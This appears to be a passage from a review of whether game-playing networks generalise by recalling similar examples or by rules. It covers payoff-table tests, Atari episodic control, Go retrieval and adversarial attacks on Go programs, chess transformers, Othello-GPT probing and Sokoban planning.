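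Comparisons with people have given mixed results. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used both similarity and rules. But after a single example, it accepted only that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that fitted a rule such as "multiples of 5". *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested whether people and models could use a made-up verb in both active and passive sentences. People almost always did, even when they attached no meaning to the verb, but the models did consistently worse on passives.

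*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models generalise mainly by analogy with stored examples. In one experiment it describes, a model turned the made-up adjective "friquish" into "friquishness", which the paper says is best explained by similarity to words such as "selfish". The rule "adjectives in -ish take -ness" gives the same answer, so this example can't distinguish analogy from rule use. Adjectives in "-ous" would be more informative, since English has both "curiosity" and "seriousness".

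### A near pair and a far pair of games

An equivalent test for games needs two similar games with different answers, and two dissimilar games that are strategically the same. The row player's payoffs in these 2×2 games meet both requirements:

| Game | Top row | Bottom row | Dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near pair, first game | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.52 | Bottom |
| Near pair, second game | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48 | Top |
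| Far pair, first game | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1 | Top |
| Far pair, second game | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | Bottom |

In the near pair, two of the row player's payoffs change by 0.04 each and the column player's payoffs stay the same. The squared distance is only 0.0032, but the dominant action reverses. In the far pair, the rows swap places for both players. The strategic situation is unchanged, but the squared distance on the row player's payoffs is 0.52, compared with about 0.67 for two random games.

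Suppose the training set contains the first game of each pair but not the second. In the near pair, a nearest-neighbour predictor copies "bottom" when the answer is "top", unless it has stored another game that is even closer. In the far pair, the first game is too distant to be much use, and copying its answer would be wrong. A network that finds dominant actions gets the second game right in both pairs. Adding the first games to the training set should also have different effects under the two accounts. If a network copies, it should get worse on the second game of the near pair and change little on that of the far pair.

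Passing the near pair is stronger evidence than failing it, because a network that looks for the dominant action but makes small errors might also fail when the margin is only 0.02. Researchers can check for this by varying the margin. If each action is dominant by a margin m in its own game, the squared distance between the games is 8m². With a margin of 0.1, the squared distance is 0.08, still about an eighth of the average for random games. A network that fails at 0.02 but succeeds at 0.1 probably has a precision problem.

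The far pair has a different weakness, which removal tests share. An equivariant network could pass merely because its designers had built in the rule that order doesn't matter. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* gives a similar case from language, in which a network with a built-in symmetry between words could recognise patterns such as ABA and ABB in words absent from its training set.

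### Rescuing the exemplar account with a better similarity measure

A defender of the exemplar account can reply that the network uses a better measure than payoff distance. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, define one that ignores payoff changes that have no effect on equilibria. For the row player, it works as follows:

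1. In each column, subtract the average of the row player's payoffs from each of them.
2. Divide all the results by a single number so that their squares add up to 1.
3. Treat the results for two games, g and h, as directions, and measure the angle between them: arccos(Σ gₖhₖ).

The angle runs from 0 to π. In the first game of the near pair, the adjusted payoffs are −½ for the top row and ½ for the bottom row in both columns. The second game has the opposite signs, so the angle between the two games is π. They are as far apart as possible for the row player by this measure, even though they are almost identical by payoff distance.

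The far pair is also at an angle of π, because swapping the rows reverses the signs there too. Marris and colleagues deal with order separately, by arranging the actions in a standard order. A predictor could reorder each game this way, find the closest stored game, copy its answer and translate it back into the original order. It would treat the far pair as the same game and answer correctly. It would also get the near pair right, because the two games match for the row player once the rows are reordered, and translating back turns "bottom" into "top".

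This measure describes a 2×2 game with two angles instead of eight payoffs, so copying needs far fewer examples. By a rough estimate, the closest of 2,000 stored games would have the same best responses as a new game more than 90% of the time. A network that passed both tests could therefore still be relying on similar games. Much of the strategic analysis would then be in the similarity measure. But Hahn and Chater's objection to turning a rule into an all-or-nothing similarity doesn't apply, because this measure comes in degrees.

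Researchers can also construct a near pair for the new measure. Suppose the row player's payoffs are (0.9, 0.51) in the top row and (0.4, 0.49) in the bottom row, and the column player always prefers the second column. The row player should choose the top row. If 0.51 falls to 0.47, the bottom row becomes the right choice, but the angle between the two games is only about 0.08. Any measure that changes gradually with the payoffs has such near pairs, because best responses change abruptly. Researchers can therefore test any version of the exemplar account that specifies its similarity measure.

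### Networks trained on one type of game

Spiliopoulos studied a related question in the 2015 article on transfer: what networks do when the type of game changes. The training games came from seven classes of 2×2 games:

- zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss
- the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both would gain if both cooperated
- discoordination games, in which one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to differ
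- the stag hunt, which has one equilibrium that is best for both players and another that is safer
- chicken, in which the players want to choose different actions
- the battle of the sexes, in which they want to coordinate but disagree about where
- games without competition, in which one outcome is best for both players and is the only equilibrium

For each class, ten networks played one another in 70,000 random games, learning in the same way as in Spiliopoulos's 3×3 simulations. An eighth group played a mixture of all seven classes. Spiliopoulos then stopped the learning and tested every group on every class. The prisoner's dilemma and games without competition make a useful comparison because both have exactly one pure equilibrium:

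| Trained on | Both play the equilibrium: prisoner's dilemma | Both play the equilibrium: no competition |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| No competition | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| All seven classes | 90.1% | 84.4% |

Networks trained on one class of games almost always played the equilibrium in that class, but almost never in the other. Players choosing at random would reach the equilibrium a quarter of the time, so the networks were carrying over a habit that gave the wrong answer. Spiliopoulos suggests that they had learned a simple shortcut. For example, choosing the outcome that is best for both players gives the equilibrium in games without competition, but leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the equilibrium action always appeared in the same position within a class, the networks could have achieved the same scores with an even simpler habit of always choosing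 that position. Swapping the rows, as in the far pair, would reveal this.

The networks trained on all seven classes did well in both the prisoner's dilemma and games without competition, and Spiliopoulos concluded that deep transfer requires varied experience. A shortcut that works in only one class produces errors in the others, so training on a mixture discourages it. However, the mixture included both of these classes, so the scores of 90.1% and 84.4% don't show transfer to an unfamiliar class. To test that, a researcher would need to train networks on six classes and test them on the seventh.

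Spiliopoulos also ran a version of the near-pair test, using a sequence of games that changed in small steps from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, then to a game without competition, then to chicken and back to the start. Games just before and just after each boundary had similar payoffs but different incentives. Most networks trained on a single class made much the same choice throughout. Those trained on the mixture changed their choices the most, but gradually. Spiliopoulos took the gradual change as a sign of both deep and superficial transfer. A network that follows a rule but is less certain near a boundary could also change gradually, since its output is a probability that varies smoothly with the payoffs.

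Networks that transferred superficially often earned higher payoffs. On the mixture of all game classes, networks trained only on stag hunts earned the highest average payoff, 0.324, while those trained on the prisoner's dilemma earned the lowest, −0.179. In the prisoner's dilemma, networks trained on that game averaged −0.109, compared with 0.107 for networks trained on chicken, and those trained on stag hunts did best. The networks trained on chicken and stag hunts earned more because they failed to play the equilibrium, which is bad for both players. This worked because their opponents had learned the same habits; a cooperative network would earn less than an opponent that defected. A high payoff is therefore poor evidence that a network has understood a game.

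### People who learn examples and people who learn rules

Psychologists have used near pairs to study how people differ in the way they learn categories. *Individual differences in category learning* (Little and McDaniel, 2014) tested people on items that differed from a training item in only one attribute but belonged to the opposite category. Some people classified them by similarity and others by the rule. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) repeated one of these tasks, in which made-up words ending in "t" were plants and those ending in "k" were animals. After learning that "lonsink" was an animal, participants had to classify "lonsint". Of the 80 people in the analysis, 20 were counted as rule learners and 60 as exemplar learners. The exemplar group included everyone who got fewer than seven of the eight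 critical items right, so some of them may have been inconsistent or guessing.

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, used extrapolation to separate rule learners from exemplar learners. They taught people to predict one quantity from another, then tested them on values outside the training range. Rule learners continued the pattern, while exemplar learners stayed close to the answers they had already seen. These tendencies partly carried over to other tasks. Herzog and Goldwater confirmed this with a larger set of tasks but, unlike McDaniel and colleagues, found no link between the tendencies and working memory.

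People can give exemplar-based answers without having set out to memorise. Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 of their participants how they had approached the made-up words. Nineteen said they had looked for a rule and failed to find one, and ten said they had neither looked for one nor found one.

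## How board-game and video-game networks behave in unfamiliar positions

In chess, Go or a video game, unlike in a one-shot game, the number of possible positions multiplies with every move. Players who rely on remembered positions will soon reach one they don't remember, and will have to use similar ones instead.

### Playing Atari games from memory

Some programs openly play this way. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that chooses actions by looking up what happened in similar situations, and tested it on five games for the Atari 2600 console. It works as follows:

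1. Compress the current screen to 64 numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between screens.
2. For each action, check whether the agent has taken it in exactly this state before. If so, its value is the highest score the agent has ever gone on to earn from there.
3. If not, find the 11 closest states in which the agent took that action and average their values.
4. Choose the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random choice.
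5. When the game ends, update the memory, replacing a stored score only if the new one is higher.

Step 3 resembles the formula in Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, except that it averages the eleven cases and weights them equally. Step 5 makes sense because these games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always have the same result. In a game of chance, the agent would keep repeating a gamble that had succeeded once.

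The agent's current state exactly matched a stored one about 60% of the time in Q\*bert, 50% in Ms. Pac-Man, 45% in Space Invaders and 10% in Frostbite and River Raid. To test the method without such repeats, Blundell and colleagues tried it in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional environments where fewer than 0.1% of states recurred. In a task where the agent collected apples and avoided lemons, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level that took A3C, a standard learning method without such a memory, over 40 million. Averaging over more neighbours also improved the agent's final scores in Labyrinth. Recall can therefore help even when states rarely repeat exactly, at least in simple tasks.

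Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, compared this agent with others on 57 Atari games. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses its weights to predict the future score from each action. The table shows the median score across the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score:

| Frames played | Episodic control | Neural episodic control | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay |
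|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (about 5 hours) | 12.8% | 16.7% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 4 million | 26.6% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 million | 45.4% | 54.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 40 million (about 185 hours) | 61.9% | 83.3% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

Recall gave the agent a large early advantage because it could repeat a success after a single experience. The improved DQN, which trains more often on informative experiences, overtook it later. Blundell and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Q\*bert and River Raid, and suggested that the other methods could generalise to less similar situations. These results are from the early years of such agents, but they still provide a baseline. The original DQN scored less after 40 million frames than an agent that looks up similar screens, so a score at that level isn't evidence of anything beyond recall.

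Neural episodic control, the new method in the comparison, also uses a memory, but it learns its own similarity measure. A network converts each screen into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that the stored values of screens with similar lists predict the score. Pritzel and colleagues explain that a similarity measure based on pixel distance can't give extra weight to small details that matter. In Pong, where the ball covers only a few pixels, the original agent scored −20.0 and the new one 20.4, close to the lowest and highest possible scores. In Q\*bert, however, the original agent scored higher.

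Atari networks without an explicit memory also depend on familiar conditions. The 2025 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* changed 17 games in 32 ways, some of which made the games easier. Most changes lowered the agents' scores, although one type of agent still averaged above human level. Greater difficulty can't explain a lower score on an easier game. The paper concludes that the agents had learned shortcuts, as Spiliopoulos suspected of networks trained on a single class of payoff tables.

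### Looking up similar positions in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Changing a single stone can reverse the outcome, so simple distance between boards is a poor guide to what to play. In *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) therefore learned a similarity measure first. They trained an ordinary network to predict moves and results on a 9×9 board, then used the values inside one of its layers, compressed to 512 numbers, to measure the distance between positions.

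The memory holds about 50 million positions from 3.5 million games played by a strong program. For each new position, the agent retrieves the nearest stored ones, along with the next ten moves, the final board and the winner of each game. A second network receives all this as extra input and learns how to use it, rather than simply copying a stored move. A search procedure then tries sequences of future moves and uses the network to judge them.

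With retrieval, the network predicted expert moves and results more accurately than the same network without it, and the full agent won more games against Pachi, an established Go program. An explicit memory also makes a removal test easy, because researchers can change the stored examples without retraining the network. Humphreys and colleagues made three such changes:

- When they reduced the memory to 1% of its size, predictions became worse than those of the network without retrieval.
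- Positions from games against Pachi were further from the stored positions than ordinary test positions were. Adding about 600,000 positions from such games brought the neighbours closer and raised the win rate.
- When they replaced the neighbours with random positions, the agent played worse. Without search, it fell below the network that had never used retrieval, but with search it stayed above it.

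The first two results show that the agent depended on having similar examples. The third suggests that training with neighbours also improved the agent's weights, because some of the benefit remained when the neighbours were useless. The agent therefore combined recall with something more general. Even the recall relied on a similarity measure from a network that had already learned a lot about Go, as with the strategic similarity measures for payoff tables in the previous section.

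### A chess network that plays without search

Most strong chess programs search through many possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn to choose good moves without this search. They took 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a chess website, and had the search program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates, and it played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

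In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may have incompatible ratings, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When both the network and Stockfish rated the network's five best moves as almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them. Programs that search remain stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero in April 2026, although these come from a different rating list.

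Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain the network's play, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training set. They found that 14.7% of their test positions from new games were in the training set, mostly positions from the opening, compared with only 1.33% of positions in a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Even if it had memorised the answer to every puzzle that was in the training set, it must have solved at least 95.3% of the others.

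Two other details support their argument. The training set has about 57 estimates for every weight in the network, so the network could hardly store each one separately. Its predictions were also about as good on new positions as on training positions, whereas a network that memorised would do much better on the training positions. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), which tests whether networks can work out the current position from a list of moves, reports a similar check. It found that 22.5% of positions in its human test games also occurred in training, and that accuracy stayed above 99.9% on the rest.

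This is strong evidence against exact recall, but weaker evidence against recall of similar positions. Ruoss and colleagues didn't test a predictor that copies Stockfish's preferred move from the closest of the 530 million stored positions. Such a predictor would probably do badly on puzzles, where moving one piece often changes the answer, but we don't know how badly. A predictor with a learned similarity measure, like the one for Go, would be harder to beat.

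### Chess positions that could not occur in training

A stronger test uses positions unlike any in the training set. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on the same collection of positions, minus about 2.5 million that can occur only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. These included all positions in which a player has more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

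This network learned only to copy Stockfish's best move, and nothing forced its moves to be legal. Mészáros and colleagues could therefore test separately whether it followed the rules of chess and whether it played well:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with a removed type of piece set | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
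| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Rearranged starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Positions with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned rules for moving pieces that carry over to new combinations of pieces. A player who copied moves from similar boards would often try to move a piece that wasn't there, especially on a board with 15 knights. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* also finds that a network of this size and type consistently makes legal moves in new configurations.

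All four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles broke the rule that a player may not move a pinned piece if that would expose the king to attack. The network made this mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so it had mostly learned this exception to how pieces normally move but didn't apply it reliably.

The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge. In the puzzles, which usually have only one good move, the network did nearly as well with unfamiliar piece sets as with ordinary ones. In game positions, its agreement with Stockfish fell by almost half. But a player with an extra queen is often winning easily and has many good moves, so the network could disagree with Stockfish without playing badly. Comparing it with a network trained on the full collection would show how much of the decline came from removing the examples.

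The results for rearranged starting positions need a similar correction. Mészáros and colleagues point out that only 12 moves are realistic candidates there, since neither Stockfish nor the network opens by moving a pawn one square. Choosing among the 12 at random would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time, so the network's 22.7% is a real but modest achievement. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best in 88.8% of these positions, compared with the 83% expected from random choice.

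On boards full of knights, the network's moves were legal but had no apparent purpose. It matched Stockfish's first choice about as often as random play would, given perhaps 60 or 70 legal moves to choose from.

To test how well the network's strategy carries over to full games, Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, the network finished third of six, 117 rating points behind the winner. In Chess960, which keeps the usual rules but shuffles the pieces on the back row, it finished fifth, 350 points behind the winner. It came last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It still won 76 of its 500 Horde games, 45 of them as Black, according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins as Black alone.

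On Lichess, however, the network's ratings were almost the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces also hurts people, because they too rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, the network's loss of strength in Chess960 shows that it depends on familiar patterns, but perhaps no more than its human opponents do. The network was an average player, far weaker than that of Ruoss and colleagues, and a stronger one might adapt better.

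The choice of unfamiliar positions also affects what a test measures. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which mainly tests language models, placed pieces at random to create positions far from known games. Familiar chess patterns depend heavily on the arrangement of pawns, so random placement breaks them and leaves positions that mostly test short calculations. A player could fail on these positions and still understand long-term strategy, or do well on them without understanding it.

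### Superhuman Go programs that lose to unusual play

Even Go programs that are far stronger than any human can fail in unfamiliar positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program trained solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though amateur players can beat the adversary. It steered the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers learned to do the same without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. More search didn't reliably help, and KataGo could lose even when it used 10 million search steps per move.

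Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions that contained the weakness. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. They then trained an attacker against each repaired program:

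| Repair | Attacker's win rate when the program used 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|
| Training from positions with the weakness (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% |

The repairs provided some protection. After each round of the second method, the program, given enough search, won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against. But attackers still beat it with new versions of the ring pattern. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the repaired program, won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

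### Recall or a rule that is wrong in places?

KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local procedure for judging whether a group of stones would survive, and that it fails on larger groups. Such a rule would work in nearly every ordinary game, so self-play would rarely correct it. The transformer also failed, so the convolutional design isn't the only cause, but a transformer could learn a faulty local procedure too.

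The original attack also worked against several other superhuman programs, and it won 2.5% of games against the transformer without further training. Independent programs seem to have made the same systematic mistake, which fits this account. However, they all learned by playing against themselves, so they probably lacked the same kinds of experience. If they were recalling similar positions, they would all have had poor examples to recall.

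The repairs look more like exemplar-based learning. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the different versions of the ring pattern about equally easy to defend against, whereas the programs learned to handle one version and then lost to the next. A player who had learned the general rule about such groups would not need to learn each version separately. But the attackers were searching for remaining errors, and a network that had learned a nearly correct rule could also lose most of its games to an opponent that reliably found the exceptions. These win rates are therefore not comparable with the chess network's scores, which are averages over positions that were not chosen to make it lose.

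A near pair like those in the previous section would help separate the explanations. Researchers could change one or two stones to break the ring in a position with a ring-shaped group that the program misjudges. The new position would be almost as different from ordinary games as the original. If the program judged the new position correctly, unfamiliarity alone couldn't explain the original mistake. If the program also misjudged many equally strange positions without rings, a lack of similar examples would be the better explanation.

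Go naturally produces pairs of nearly identical positions with different outcomes. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone in its path can decide whether the group escapes. Beginners learn this pattern early, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the strong program ELF OpenGo often mishandled it.

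Nim makes the problem clearer because its exact rule is known. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can work out who should win by writing the pile sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) have two ones in each column, so the player to move should lose. Changing any one pile makes at least one count odd, and the player to move should then win. The positions most similar to a losing one therefore have the opposite answer, as in the odd-or-even task that small transformers learned.

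*Impartial Games* (2022) found that programs trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, had more difficulty with Nim as the board grew. This shows that they hadn't learned the rule for large boards, but not that they were recalling examples instead. We would expect this difficulty if they judged positions by similarity, but odd-or-even rules like Nim's are also hard to learn from data with errors, and self-play produces many errors at first because both players are weak.

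A network can contain a useful procedure and still choose the wrong move. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's network, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override it.

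## What the insides of game-playing networks show

Because different computations can produce the same choices, researchers also examine how a network computes its answer. They can record every number in the calculation, change some of them and rerun the steps that follow, which nobody can do with a human player.

### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a network passes numbers called activations to the next. In probing, researchers record the activations for many positions and train a small separate program, called a probe, to use them to predict a fact about each position, such as whether a square is occupied. If the probe predicts correctly for new positions, the activations contain information about that fact. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can do little computation of its own.

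A high score can still mislead, because the fact may be obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing the score with a floor, which is the score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

share of headroom recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that scores 0.9 out of a possible 1 has recovered a third of the possible improvement over a floor of 0.85, but five sixths of it over a floor of 0.4. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies of language models and found that some of their claims held up, while the input text alone largely explained others.

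Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect the output. Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they change some activations, let the later layers run as usual, and see whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they replace activations with ones from the same network run on a different position.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was the list of moves so far, without the board or the rules, and its task was to predict a legal next move, not to win. Its top prediction was illegal in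 0.01% of cases.

Li and colleagues also removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole games but not of similar positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and every missing game is a rotation or mirror image of one that could still occur in training.

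A probe with one hidden layer read the state of each square from the network's seventh layer with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. Linear probes did badly at first, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that they failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Linear probes that use the network's labels read the board accurately by the fourth layer.

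To test whether the network uses this internal board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. On boards that legal play cannot produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. No training game contained such a board, so the network can't have been recalling one.

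However, the result is narrow. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that a "world model" in this kind of research is a representation of the current state, not a way to predict what will happen next. The random games also contained no strategy to learn.

Training data matters too. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 championship games, and it predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, this network could accept a move after one and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. It apparently depended on familiar sequences of moves. The version trained on random games had these problems to a lesser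 extent, although Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a different doubt by testing how networks extrapolate from a small amount of new information. Othello networks tended to generalise based on which next moves were legal rather than on the board itself. A network could therefore represent the board accurately and still treat two different positions alike because they allow the same moves.

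### A collection of local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Lin and colleagues, suggests that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board by combining many rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belonged to the player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

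Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in the choice of legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Individual neurons (single activations) in three of the later layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a short decision tree to each neuron. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

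Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons affect the predictions as their rules suggest, but most of the probabilities didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways of finding legal moves.

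A collection of heuristics is neither recall nor general reasoning. The rule about A4 doesn't compare the current game with any past game, and it applies whatever the rest of the board looks like. But it covers only one line in one place and is sometimes wrong. The mixture of tendencies in Zizzo and Sgroi's networks may have been such a collection.

The three accounts predict different errors. A network that copies should do worse as positions become less similar to their closest training examples. A network with a general procedure should fail mainly when two actions are almost equally good. A network with many heuristics should fail when several of them are wrong together or when none applies, which can happen whether or not the position resembles a training example.

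A collection of rules can be hard to distinguish from an algorithm, though. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' report pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks. If a transformer did all the checks at once, they could look like unrelated rules. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole collection. By that standard, nine neurons that each checked one cell of a 3×3 payoff table for a pure equilibrium would together be an exact algorithm. The A4 rule is different because it is only approximately right, but Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that Othello-GPT had also learned a single compact procedure.

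Language models seem to do some arithmetic with heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes neurons that respond when the answer falls within a certain range or contains certain digits. But the small transformers that Quirke and colleagues trained on addition learned an exact method for carrying, so transformers can learn either heuristics or exact methods.

### Future moves in a chess network

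Choosing a good move in chess often requires predicting the opponent's reply. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, running it without the program's usual search. This network is at least as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess transformer. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can find which squares hold the information that matters.

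Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The experiment went as follows:

1. Make a small change to the board that spoils the best move but has little effect on the weaker network.
2. Run the strong network on the changed board and save its activations.
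3. Run it on the original board, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

Replacing the tenth-layer activations of the square where the player's second move would end (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

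Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network, called an attention head, that often carries information from the later move's destination to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million weights that control how much one square draws on another. Setting one of them to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

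The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Evidence from other attention heads suggests that it also works out what a piece could do from its new square, which it wouldn't need to do if it simply retrieved the whole sequence from similar training positions. These heads follow the ways that particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using information at its future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

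There is less evidence that the network uses the opponent's reply. The destination of the opponent's move was not unusually important, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that probes could read information about the opponent's moves, but that patching had no significant direct effect when those moves went to squares not shared with other moves.

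Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting one often led the network to choose the other. However, the mechanism depended on the type of puzzle. The most important attention head had its largest effect when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, and a much smaller effect in other cases. Such captures occur in 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. The network may therefore have several specialised forms of look-ahead.

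Learned preferences can override look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the choice at an earlier layer was correct but the final output was different. The signs of look-ahead were still there, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of these puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

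Many of the missed solutions were sacrifices, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles but failed some it had previously solved. The same network therefore contains both a rule of thumb, the preference for safety, and a more exact calculation.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

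Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of a network that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate,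 which suggests that it was still working them out.

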